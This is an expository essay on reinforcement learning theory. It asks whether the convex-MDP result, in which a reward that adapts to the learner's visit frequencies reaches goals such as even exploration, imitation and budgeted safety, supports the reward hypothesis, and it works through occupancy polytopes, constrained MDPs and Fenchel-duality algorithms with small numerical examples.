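# Whether adaptively changing rewards show that scalar reward is enough

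## What it would mean for scalar reward to be enough

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act well in an environment. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number (a "scalar"), and it learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. A chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a walking robot might get a reward in proportion to its forward motion. The designer states the goal entirely through these numbers. Researchers have long debated whether such numbers can express every goal that a person might want an agent to have, and they still disagree.

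Part of the disagreement concerns goals about how often something happens. A person may want a robot to visit all the rooms of a building equally often, or to enter a dangerous area on no more than one step in a hundred. No single visit is right or wrong under such a goal, since only the pattern of visits matters. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) showed that an ordinary reward-maximising learner can reach a large class of these goals, the convex ones, if a second algorithm keeps changing the reward in response to what the learner has done. One can take this as support for the view that scalar reward is enough, or object that a reward which depends on the learner's own past behaviour no longer states the task. To judge between these readings, we need the mathematical setting and a definition of "enough".

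### Policies, returns and occupancy

The usual model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. Sutton and Barto point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) that this is a restriction on the state more than on the environment, because the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low, and its actions are to search, to wait, or (when the battery is low) to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

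A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. A fixed reward is an unchanging function r(s, a) that assigns one number to each pair of a state s and an action a. Researchers score a policy by its expected rewards, either averaged per step over the long run or summed with discounting. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

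The central object in what follows is the occupancy measure, written d. It records the share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. In the discounted case,

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

where the factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one. A small example helps. Let a robot start in room A of a two-room house. In either room it can stay or move to the other, and γ is 0.9. If the robot moves to room B at once and stays there for good, its occupancy measure puts 0.1 on "move, in A" (the first step) and 0.9 on "stay, in B". If it moves at every step, it spends about 0.53 of its discounted time in A and 0.47 in B.

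Expected return now takes two lines. Start from the discounted sum, group its terms by state-action pair, and the occupancy measure appears:

$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

$$= \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a) \;=\; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a).$$

So the return is the inner product of reward and occupancy, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Zahavy and colleagues prove this well-known identity for both the discounted and the average case. It means that a fixed reward assigns one number to each state-action pair, and a visit to that pair always counts for that number, however many other visits the agent makes. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step in room B, the policy of moving there for good has a return of 0.9 and the alternating policy has a return of 0.47. A policy whose occupancy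 is halfway between theirs has a return exactly halfway between theirs. In this sense a fixed reward always defines a linear goal, and conversely, any linear function of the occupancy measure defines a fixed reward.

### The achievable occupancy measures

An agent cannot divide its time just as it pleases, because it has to get from one state to another. The share of time it spends in a state must match the share that flows in from other states, plus a contribution from the starting position:

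$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a').$$

Here d₀ is the distribution of starting states. These equations, together with the requirement that no share is negative, define a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon (*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Every point in the polytope corresponds to some policy. That policy's probability of taking action a in state s is d(s, a) divided by the total share of state s.

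The polytope's corners matter most. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves that the corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies, and that neighbouring corners differ in the action at a single state. The theorem covers long-run averages in finite MDPs where every stationary policy eventually settles into one set of recurring states. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding result for discounting. In the two-room house, the polytope is a triangle with corners "stay in A", "move to B and stay", and "keep moving". Two of the four deterministic policies share a corner because both keep the robot in A and differ only in what it would do in B, which it never enters.

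An agent can reach the points between corners with either a policy mixture or a single randomising policy. A policy mixture draws one of several policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. For example, if the robot stays in A for good with probability 4/9 and otherwise moves to B at once and stays there, its expected discounted time splits equally between the rooms. A randomising policy that moves to B with probability 1/9 at every step in A, and never leaves B, produces the same split. In individual runs, the robot following the mixture either never leaves A or leaves at once, while the robot following the randomising policy typically stays in A for a while before leaving. The occupancy measure averages over runs, so it is the same in both cases, and any goal that depends only on the occupancy measure can't distinguish them.

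A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, though it may also reach it along a whole edge. Every fixed reward therefore has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

### Convex goals

A convex goal replaces the inner product with a convex function f, which need not be linear. Convexity means that the value of f at an average of two occupancy measures is never more than the average of its values at the two. An MDP in which the task is to find an achievable d that minimises f(d) is a convex MDP. The standard problem is the special case f(d) = −r · d. Some researchers flip the sign and call the same class of problems concave utility reinforcement learning, as in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). Changing variables from policies to occupancy measures helps because it reveals what *Mathematical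 methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes as a "hidden convexity". The search over policies is in general not a convex problem, but the same search over occupancy measures is.

Exploring evenly is the simplest case. A designer might want an agent to see all of its environment before anyone has decided what the agent is for. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its time. It is zero if the agent stays in one state and greatest if it spends equal time in every state. The goal is to minimise negative entropy, f(d) = Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the share of time spent in state s. In the two-room house, staying in A scores 0, moving to B for good scores −0.33, and moving constantly scores −0.692. An equal split scores −0.693, the lowest possible value, and no deterministic policy attains it. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) gave an algorithm for this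 goal that already recomputed the reward in each round from the policies found so far.

A designer can also ask the agent to imitate how often an expert visits each state and action. The designer estimates the expert's occupancy measure d_E from demonstrations, and the agent then minimises a distance between d and d_E, such as the sum of squared differences. The designer doesn't need to know what reward, if any, the expert was pursuing. Zahavy and colleagues trace this formulation to Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work on apprenticeship learning. Other versions use different distances. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the problem stays convex.

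The remaining case is to earn reward within a safety budget. Suppose room B gives a reward of 1 per step but exposes the robot to a hazard, and the designer allows the robot to spend at most half of its discounted time there. Without the budget, the robot would move to B for good and earn 0.9. With the budget, the best deterministic policy is to keep moving between rooms, which earns 0.47. A policy that leaves A with probability 1/9 at each step and then stays in B uses the whole budget and earns 0.50. Reward and hazard are both linear in d, but the limit on the hazard takes the problem outside the standard form because it cuts off part of the triangle and creates new corners. The goal can be written as one function f, equal to minus the return inside the budget and infinity outside it.

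Convexity excludes some goals about frequency, such as training several policies to be as different from one another as possible. Zahavy and colleagues find that DIAYN, a well-known method for this, maximises the same convex quantity that GAIL, an imitation method, minimises. Only the minimisation problem is a convex MDP.

### Two hypotheses and three senses of "enough"

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes him as saying that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...". The 2018 textbook repeats the sentence almost word for word.

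In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, propose the newer reward-is-enough hypothesis, that "Intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as ...". In a footnote, they warn against confusing it with the older reward hypothesis. The older hypothesis concerns whether rewards can represent all goals, while the newer one concerns the abilities that arise when an agent pursues any one of them. For example, an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects might, to do this really well, have to learn to navigate to beaches, understand tides, invent tools and persuade people to help. By reward they mean a scalar, which Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) confirm in *Scalar reward is not enough* before attacking the hypothesis on that point.

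The word "enough" can therefore carry at least three claims, and they come apart.

(1) A designer can state every goal as a reward function. This is the stating sense, which is the one the reward hypothesis uses. Bowling and colleagues make the hypothesis precise by treating a goal as a preference ordering over the histories an agent might experience. The hypothesis then holds for that goal if some reward function, with a suitable discount, ranks all policies in the same order. Sutton and Barto also treat reward as a statement of the task. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they place the computation of reward outside the agent, however much the agent knows about it, because "it defines the task facing the agent".

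Whether scalar reward is enough in this sense depends heavily on which rewards are allowed. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) allows only rewards that depend on the current state of the environment, and finds tasks that no such reward captures. In one, a robot should keep circling a grid in the same direction, whether clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already travelling, which the reward cannot take into account. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward to a language whose expressive power can be tested. On that view, the circling task is a meaning that the language of such rewards cannot express.

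(2) In the training sense, scalar reward is enough if a designer can lead a learner to every goal while sending it only a scalar signal. Abel and colleagues use a thought experiment that helps separate this from the stating sense. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind and translates it into a generator that supplies a learning signal to Bob, the learner. Bob sees only the signal, but the generator need not be a fixed table of rewards. It could represent the goal in some other form and set rewards based on what Bob does. Similarly, a riding instructor who only calls out marks out of ten may work from an idea of good riding that no fixed list of marks would capture, and the pupil may still learn to ride well.

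Sutton's phrase "a received scalar signal" allows for such an instructor. Bowling and colleagues note that the agent might compute the signal from its own observations, or an external observer might supply it. But they require a reward function in either case, so the training sense is looser than what they set out to settle.

(3) Reward maximisation accounts for intelligence. This is the explaining sense, which Silver and his co-authors defend. It could be true even if the stating sense fails, since the pebble collector would need its many abilities whether or not some other goal lacks a reward function. The stating sense also does not imply it. Silver and colleagues accept that one could in principle induce any behaviour with a reward made for the purpose, and they describe their own hypothesis as much stronger than that. Bowling and colleagues explicitly connect the two senses. They argue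 that if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, and if rewards can express all goals, then success at reinforcement learning would suffice for building artificial intelligence. This inference needs both premises.

### What the convex MDP result claims

Zahavy and colleagues prove that any algorithm for the standard problem can serve as a subroutine for the convex one. In each round, the learner maximises a scalar reward, which changes from round to round. The average of the learner's occupancy measures converges to a solution of the convex goal. The result is about training, and it covers convex goals in MDPs with finitely many states and actions.

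*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* denies that a fixed reward can state every convex goal. Its abstract says that convex goals "cannot be formulated using stationary reward functions", meaning rewards that do not change over time. Taken literally this is too strong, because linear functions are convex and every linear goal has a fixed reward. The paper's lemma is only that there exist an MDP and a convex f for which no fixed reward has the same set of solutions. This is because every fixed reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and some convex goals do not. An earlier abstract with the same title, for the ICML conference, said more carefully that such goals "cannot, in general, be formulated in this manner".

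The title of the convex MDP paper plainly echoes the 2021 hypothesis, and Satinder Singh co-wrote both that paper and *Reward is enough*. He also co-wrote the study with Alice and Bob, as did Doina Precup, another co-author of *Reward is enough*, so these are hardly rival camps. But the main text of the convex MDP paper mentions neither the 2021 hypothesis nor the reward hypothesis, and it does not claim to confirm or refute either one. Readers have to infer for themselves any bearing the theorem has on the reward hypothesis. The paper's title is compatible with its abstract, because a designer may have no fixed reward that states a goal and still be able to train a learner to reach it with rewards alone.

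## Why some convex goals have no fixed reward

The claim that some convex goals have no fixed reward rests on one lemma with a very short proof. Write K for the polytope of achievable occupancy measures. Zahavy and colleagues prove that there exist an MDP and a convex function f for which no fixed reward r satisfies

$$\arg\max_{d \in K} \; r \cdot d \;=\; \arg\min_{d \in K} \; f(d).$$

The left side is the set of occupancy measures that earn the most reward, and the right side is the set of those that solve the convex goal.

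The proof uses only the fact that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy. The set on the left therefore always contains the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, but for some convex goals the set on the right contains no such measure. The paper's example is negative entropy. In the two-room house, for instance, no deterministic policy splits the robot's time equally, as this goal requires.

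The same argument also rules out a requirement weaker than equality, that every policy that maximises the reward solves the goal, whenever the goal has no deterministic solution. At least one maximiser is always deterministic, so it can't solve such a goal. The weaker requirement would have been enough in practice, because any maximiser a learner found would be a solution.

### An example with one state

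The smallest example has one state and two actions, a and b. Let x be the share of time the agent spends on a. The polytope is then just the line segment from x = 0 to x = 1, and its two corners are the policies "always b" and "always a". Suppose the goal is to take action a 70 percent of the time. For instance, a teacher may want a practice program to set new problems (a) on 70 percent of occasions and revision (b) on the rest. As a convex goal, this is to minimise

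$$f(x) = (x - 0.7)^2.$$

The solution x = 0.7 scores 0, while "always a" scores 0.09 and "always b" scores 0.49.

No fixed reward makes x = 0.7 the only maximiser. If the rewards for the two actions are r_a and r_b, the return is r_a x + r_b (1 − x), which is a straight line in x. The only maximiser is x = 1 if r_a is larger and x = 0 if r_b is larger. If they are equal, every x from 0 to 1 is a maximiser. For example, if the rewards were 0.7 and 0.3, in proportion to the desired shares, "always a" would earn 0.7 per step and the 70/30 split would earn only 0.58.

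Larger environments work the same way but have more dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the dimension of the polytope in the discounted case as |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This is 1 for the teacher's program and 2 for the two-room house. The maximisers of a fixed reward always form a face of the polytope, meaning a corner, an edge, a higher-dimensional side or the whole polytope. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the same condition in terms of policies. A set of policies is the optimal set for some fixed reward exactly when each state can be given a list of permitted actions so that the set consists of all the policies that take only permitted actions. (States that a policy never visits are an exception, since its choices there make no difference.) The reward can then be 0 for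 a permitted action and −1 for any other. In the one-state example, the possible lists are {a}, {b} and {a, b}, matching the three cases above. A list of permitted actions can't specify the proportions in which to take them.

The lemma's requirement that the reward and the goal have the same solutions can also be stricter than a designer needs. Suppose the teacher wants new problems at least 70 percent of the time. This goal is also convex, and its solutions are all the values of x from 0.7 to 1. They don't form a face of the segment, so no fixed reward has exactly these solutions. But a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b leads the learner to x = 1, which meets the goal. If the target is exactly 70 percent, no fixed reward leads the learner to a policy that meets it.

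### The optimum does maximise a fixed reward

The failure is narrower than it may seem, because the solution of a convex goal always maximises some fixed reward. The reason is the first-order condition, a standard fact about minima. Suppose that f is differentiable and that d\* minimises it over K. Let d be any other achievable occupancy measure. Since K is convex, the whole line from d\* to d lies inside it. If we move a small fraction ε of the way along this line, f changes by about ε ∇f(d\*) · (d − d\*), where the gradient ∇f(d\*) lists how fast f rises with each entry of the occupancy measure. This change can't be negative, or d\* would not be a minimum. So for every d in K,

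$$\nabla f(d^*) \cdot (d - d^*) \ge 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad -\nabla f(d^*) \cdot d^* \;\ge\; -\nabla f(d^*) \cdot d.$$

The vector −∇f(d\*) has one number for each state-action pair, so it is a fixed reward. The inequality on the right means no policy earns more of this reward than d\*.

However, many other policies may earn just as much. In the one-state example, the derivative of f is 2(x − 0.7), which is zero at x = 0.7. The reward is therefore zero for both actions, and every policy maximises it. The same thing happens with even exploration in the two-room house. The gradient for each room is log d(s) + 1, which is about 0.31 for both rooms when the robot splits its time equally. The reward is therefore about −0.31 per step in either room, so every policy earns the same amount.

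If d\* is not a corner, no fixed reward can make it the only optimum. It is a weighted average of several corners, and its return under any fixed reward is the same weighted average of their returns. None of those returns can exceed the maximum, so if d\* has the maximum return, all of those corners must have it too. For example, any fixed reward that makes the 70/30 split optimal also makes "always a" and "always b" optimal.

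The reward −∇f(d\*) can still carry some information about the solution. If we add a third action c to the example and minimise (d(a) − 0.7)² + d(c), where d(a) and d(c) are the shares of time spent on a and c, the solution is 70 percent a, 30 percent b and no c. The reward at the solution is 0 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c. A learner that maximises this reward will avoid c but may divide its time between a and b in any way. This is why Zahavy and colleagues warn that knowing the optimal reward is not, in general, enough to recover the solution.

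### When a fixed reward is enough

A fixed reward does suffice when d\* is a corner and the only maximiser of −∇f(d\*). Suppose the teacher still prefers a 70/30 split but also values each new problem at 1, so the goal is to minimise (x − 0.7)² − x. The best achievable point is now x = 1. The derivative there is −0.4, so the reward is 0.4 for a and 0 for b, and "always a" is the only policy that maximises it.

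This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the agent should imitate an expert who always takes action a, then f(x) = (x − 1)². The solution is again the corner x = 1, but the derivative there is zero, so the resulting reward makes every policy optimal. A different fixed reward, 1 for a and 0 for b, singles out the solution. Skalse and Abate point out that every deterministic policy is optimal for some fixed reward, and the designer can choose the reward so that no other occupancy measure is optimal. For a convex goal with exactly one solution, a fixed reward can therefore single out the solution if and only if it is a corner. But the designer may need to know the solution already to write down such a reward.

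All this concerns only the best policies. Skalse and Abate prefer to ask whether a reward ranks all policies in the right order, because a learner in a complex environment will rarely find the best one. Bowling and colleagues also treat a goal as a full ranking. Many more convex goals fail this test. For example, suppose an expert always takes the first of three actions, and an agent should minimise the squared distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's. A fixed reward for the first action makes the right policy optimal, but it doesn't rank imperfect imitators correctly. Suppose two imitators both take the first action 40 percent of the time. The first imitator takes the second action the remaining 60 percent of the time, while the second imitator takes the second and third actions 30 percent of the time each. Their squared distances from the expert are 0.72 and 0.54, so the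 goal ranks the second imitator higher. By symmetry, any fixed reward that agrees with the goal must treat the second and third actions alike, so it gives both imitators the same return.

### A budget that no merged reward can enforce

Goals with a budget or a quota are a more practical example of the same failure. In these problems, called constrained MDPs, the agent maximises one reward while keeping its return on one or more other rewards above a threshold. Combining the rewards into a single weighted sum does not always work. Szepesvári (2020) explains why in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, and calls the mistake the "scalarization fallacy".

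His example has two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay or move right. In the right state, it can only stay. There are two rewards:

| Action | Main reward | Constrained reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the left state | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | +1 | −1 |
| Stay in the right state | +1 | +1 |

The agent should maximise the main reward while keeping its expected constrained reward at zero or above. To keep the arithmetic simple, Szepesvári sets the discount factor to zero, so only the first step counts. The agent starts in the left state with probability β, and its policy is a single number p, the probability of staying there. Its expected main reward is 1 − βp, so it would like p to be small. Its expected constrained reward is 1 − 2β + βp, which is zero or more only if p is at least (2β − 1)/β. When β is greater than one half, the best policy is therefore

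$$p^* = \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}.$$

For example, suppose the agent starts on the left three times out of four (β = 0.75). Each start on the right adds one unit of the constrained reward, and each move from left to right subtracts one. The constraint therefore lets the agent move in a quarter of all runs, which is a third of the runs that start on the left. The best policy then stays on the left with probability p\* = 2/3 and earns a main reward of 0.5. The only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint is always to stay, which earns 0.25. The best policy also depends on the starting probabilities, and at β = 0.6, p\* falls to 1/3. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting point.

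Now merge the rewards. A Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a price on the constraint, so the merged reward is the main reward plus λ times the constrained one. Its expected value is

$$(1 - \beta p) + \lambda\,(1 - 2\beta + \beta p) \;=\; 1 + \lambda(1 - 2\beta) + \beta p\,(\lambda - 1).$$

If λ is below 1, the best choice is p = 0, which violates the constraint. If λ is above 1, the best choice is p = 1, which satisfies the constraint but wastes half of the achievable main reward. The optimal multiplier is λ = 1, where staying and moving earn the same, so every p is optimal. The merged problem has the right optimal value, 0.5 when β = 0.75, but every policy achieves it, including those that violate the constraint. The multiplier has the same role here as the gradient in the one-state example.

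Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If your opponent chooses uniformly at random, you break even on average whatever you do, even if you always play rock. But if you always play rock, your opponent could switch to paper. Only the uniform strategy leaves your opponent nothing to exploit. In the constrained problem, the multiplier λ corresponds to the opponent. All policies tie at λ = 1, but they differ if an opponent can then reset λ to make the merged value as low as possible. With β = 0.75 and p = 0, the constraint fails by 0.5, and raising λ lowers the merged value without limit. With p = 1, there is 0.25 to spare, and setting λ to zero lowers the value to 0.25. Only at p = 2/3 does the value stay at 0.5 for every λ. So a solution has to do well against every multiplier, and a learner that faces only one fixed multiplier can't tell whether its policy does.

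Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem with long-run averages, so it does not depend on a zero discount factor. Their agent moves between a base and two sites it must monitor. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It should spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability achieves this, with a third of the time in each place. A merged reward gives 1 at the base and a separate value at each site. If both values are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends too little time at one or both sites. If one value is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays at that site for good. The optimal policy maximises the merged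 reward only when both values equal 1, and then every policy does.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every solution of a constrained problem also maximises the merged reward with the optimal multipliers. Merging is therefore safe if that reward has only one maximiser. But they expect multiple maximisers to be common, because a merged reward always has a deterministic maximiser, while constrained problems often have only randomised solutions.

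Szepesvári cites a result that a problem with n constraints always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. With a single constraint, then, the agent can take a fixed action in every state except perhaps one. He also accepts that randomising can be hard to defend. If a website randomly chooses what each customer sees, its owners may struggle to explain or reproduce what it did. A designer could allow only deterministic policies, and some fixed reward would then pick out the best of them. But this can reduce the main reward, which is halved in the two-state example. Szepesvári also shows that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

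Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for anyone who starts with constraints of this kind. His argument assumes that the merged problem has the same states and actions as the original. He still sees a role for reward-maximising methods, since an algorithm that keeps readjusting the multiplier can use them.

### A different test: sets of acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues also proved that fixed rewards cannot capture every task, but their theorem is a different result because they define a task differently. In the definition closest to the lemma, the designer divides the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A fixed reward captures the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and all the others earn strictly less.

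Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose the environment switches between the states at every step, whatever the agent does. The four deterministic policies are then the corners of a square, and the two acceptable ones are at opposite corners. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, the centre of the square is optimal too, because it is halfway between them. But the centre is also halfway between the two unacceptable policies, so they must be optimal as well.

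A looser version of the test allows acceptable policies to earn different amounts, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. This helps with some tasks. For example, if only "action 2 in both states" is unacceptable, rewarding action 1 more than action 2 in each state is enough. It doesn't help when the acceptable policies are at opposite corners of the square. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that a single reward with a threshold can separate the two groups only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of unacceptable ones. Here, mixing either group can produce the centre of the square. Two rewards, each with its own threshold, can separate the groups.

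Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used an efficient algorithm to find a suitable reward for each set or show that none exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The one-state example shows how this test differs from the lemma. It has only two deterministic policies, "always a" and "always b", and a fixed reward can make either or both optimal, so every possible set of acceptable policies has a fixed reward. The 70/30 goal still has none, because its solution is randomised and so cannot be in any of these sets. The lemma depends on goals that require randomising, whereas Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies and find the difficulty in how acceptable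 policies combine. The example also shows that their theorem does not apply to every environment. Abel and Ho informally restate it as holding for any finite environment, but the original claim is only that some environments have tasks with no fixed reward.

Convex goals can partly succeed where fixed rewards fail this test. In the environment that switches between two states, let the goal be to use action 2 exactly half of the time, by minimising the squared difference between its share and one half. The only deterministic policies that solve this are the two acceptable ones, which no fixed reward could separate from the others. But an agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to always use action 1 or always use action 2 also solves it. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent follows a policy that the designer ruled out.

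## How a changing reward reaches a convex goal

A fixed reward defines a linear goal, but a convex goal is usually curved. Zahavy and colleagues represent the curve with straight lines, each corresponding to a fixed reward. Their algorithm switches between these rewards as the learner's record of state visits changes.

### From a curve to a game

A smooth convex function never falls below any of its tangent lines, and at each point it touches one of them. Its value at a point is therefore the height of the highest tangent there. Take the teacher who wants new problems 70 percent of the time, so that f(x) = (x − 0.7)². The tangent with slope λ is the line

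$$\lambda x - \left(0.7\lambda + \tfrac{1}{4}\lambda^2\right).$$

At x = 1, the highest tangent has slope 0.6, and its height is 0.6 − 0.51 = 0.09, which equals f(1).

The term in brackets is the Fenchel conjugate of f, written f\*(λ). It measures how far one has to lower a line of slope λ through the origin until it only just touches the curve. In a larger environment, λ is a vector with one entry for each state-action pair, and the definition is

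$$f^*(\lambda) = \max_{y}\,\big[\lambda\cdot y - f(y)\big].$$

(Strictly, this is a supremum, since there may be no largest value.) If f is convex and meets a mild continuity condition, the highest tangent gives back f itself:

$$f(d) = \max_{\lambda}\,\big[\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\big].$$

Minimising f over the polytope K of achievable occupancy measures is therefore the same problem as

$$\min_{d\in K}\;\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\;\big[\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\big],$$

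where Λ is the set of gradients that f takes on K, together with their limits. This is a zero-sum game. The policy player chooses d to make the expression in brackets small, and the cost player chooses λ to make it large. For any given λ, the term f\*(λ) is a constant, so the policy player only has to minimise λ · d. That is the standard reinforcement learning problem with the fixed reward −λ. Each entry of λ works as a charge for visiting the corresponding state-action pair.

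Because both sides choose from convex sets, the minimax theorem applies, and the value of the game is the same whichever side commits first. In the teacher's example, the payoff to the cost player is λ(x − 0.7) − λ²/4. If the cost player commits first, the policy player answers a positive λ with x = 0 and a negative λ with x = 1. The payoff is negative either way, so the cost player's best choice is λ = 0, which guarantees a payoff of 0, the lowest value of f. But at λ = 0 every x gives the same payoff, so the optimal λ doesn't determine the optimal policy. The lemma on fixed rewards describes this problem, which is why the algorithm has to play the game over many rounds.

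### The algorithm

Zahavy and colleagues adapted their algorithm from a general method for solving such games, which Abernethy and Wang published in 2017. Each round k has two steps:

1. The cost player reads the occupancy measures d¹, …, dᵏ⁻¹ of all earlier policies and issues a cost vector λᵏ.
2. The policy player trains on the reward −λᵏ and returns a policy with occupancy measure dᵏ.

After N rounds, the output is the average of the N occupancy measures. A policy mixture that draws one of the N policies at random has this occupancy measure.

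The designer still has to choose a rule for each player. A simple rule for the cost player is follow-the-leader, which picks the λ that would have earned the most against all the earlier policies together. That total is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\big[\lambda\cdot d^j - f^*(\lambda)\big] \;=\; (k-1)\,\big[\lambda\cdot \bar d^{\,k-1} - f^*(\lambda)\big],$$

where d̄ᵏ⁻¹ is the average of the occupancy measures so far. The expression in brackets on the right is the height of a tangent at the point d̄ᵏ⁻¹. The highest tangent there is the one that touches f at that point, and its slope is the gradient of f. So the policy player receives the reward

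$$-\lambda^k = -\nabla f(\bar d^{\,k-1}).$$

The designer therefore doesn't need to compute the conjugate, because the reward is the negative gradient of f at d̄, the learner's average visit frequencies so far. For imitating an expert, where f is half the squared distance to the expert's frequencies d_E, the reward is d_E − d̄. It is positive for state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner has so far. For even exploration, the reward for a state is −log d̄(s) − 1, which is higher for states the learner has rarely visited.

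In the teacher's example, the reward of a (new problems) relative to b (revision) is 1.4 minus twice the share of a so far. Let the policy player always find the best policy for the current reward, and start it with "always a". The first ten rounds then go as follows:

| Round | Share of a so far | Reward of a relative to b | Policy | Share of a afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | always a | 1.00 |
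| 2 | 1.00 | −0.60 | always b | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | always a | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.07 | always a | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.10 | always b | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | always a | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.07 | always a | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.03 | always b | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.15 | always a | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.07 | always a | 0.70 |

The reward favors "always a" when the share of a is below 70 percent and "always b" when it is above. After ten rounds the share is exactly 70 percent. It moves off target again in round 11, but the deviations shrink as the record grows. Each round of "always a" adds 0.3 to the surplus of new problems over the target, and each round of "always b" subtracts 0.7. The surplus therefore stays between −0.7 and 0.3, so after k rounds the share is at most 0.7/k away from the target.

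Several older algorithms are special cases of this one, each with particular players. If the cost player follows the leader and the policy player finds the best policy in each round, the result is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classic method for minimising a convex function over a polytope. Zahavy and colleagues point out that one of Abbeel and Ng's two apprenticeship learning algorithms has this form. The other, the max-margin algorithm, is a faster variant. Instead of weighting all rounds equally, it finds the best weights for all the policies so far in each round. In the teacher's example, this variant would finish after two rounds, since it could give "always a" a weight of 0.7 and "always b" a weight of 0.3. If f is smooth and curved enough everywhere, the variant's error shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round.

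### Why the average converges

The proof depends only on the two players' regrets. Let L(d, λ) = λ · d − f\*(λ) be the payoff, which the policy player tries to minimize and the cost player tries to maximize. The policy player's average regret, R_π, is the average payoff over the rounds minus the lowest average any single policy would have achieved against the same sequence of λs. The cost player's average regret, R_λ, is the highest average any single λ would have achieved against the same sequence of policies, minus the actual average.

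The value of f at the average policy is the height of the highest tangent there. Since L is linear in d apart from a constant, the payoff at the average is the average of the payoffs:

$$f(\bar d^{\,N}) = \max_\lambda L(\bar d^{\,N},\lambda) = \max_\lambda \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N L(d^k,\lambda).$$

The right-hand side is what the best single λ would have earned. By the definition of the cost player's regret, this is what the cost player really earned plus R_λ. By the definition of the policy player's regret, the amount that really changed hands is what the best single policy would have paid plus R_π. So

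$$f(\bar d^{\,N}) = \min_{d\in K}\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N L(d,\lambda^k) + R_\pi + R_\lambda.$$

The best single policy pays no more than a solution d\* of the convex goal would have paid. And d\* never pays more than f(d\*) in any round, because no tangent rises above f. Therefore

$$f(\bar d^{\,N}) - f(d^*) \;\le\; R_\pi + R_\lambda.$$

If both average regrets go to zero, the average policy approaches the optimum. The proof doesn't require any individual policy to be good.

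In the ten-round run, if both actions have zero reward in the first round, the cost player's average regret is 0.095 and the policy player's is −0.073. The policy player's regret is negative because that player sees each reward before responding, and so does better than any single policy could. The bound on the error is the sum of the two average regrets, 0.022, and the true error after ten rounds is 0.

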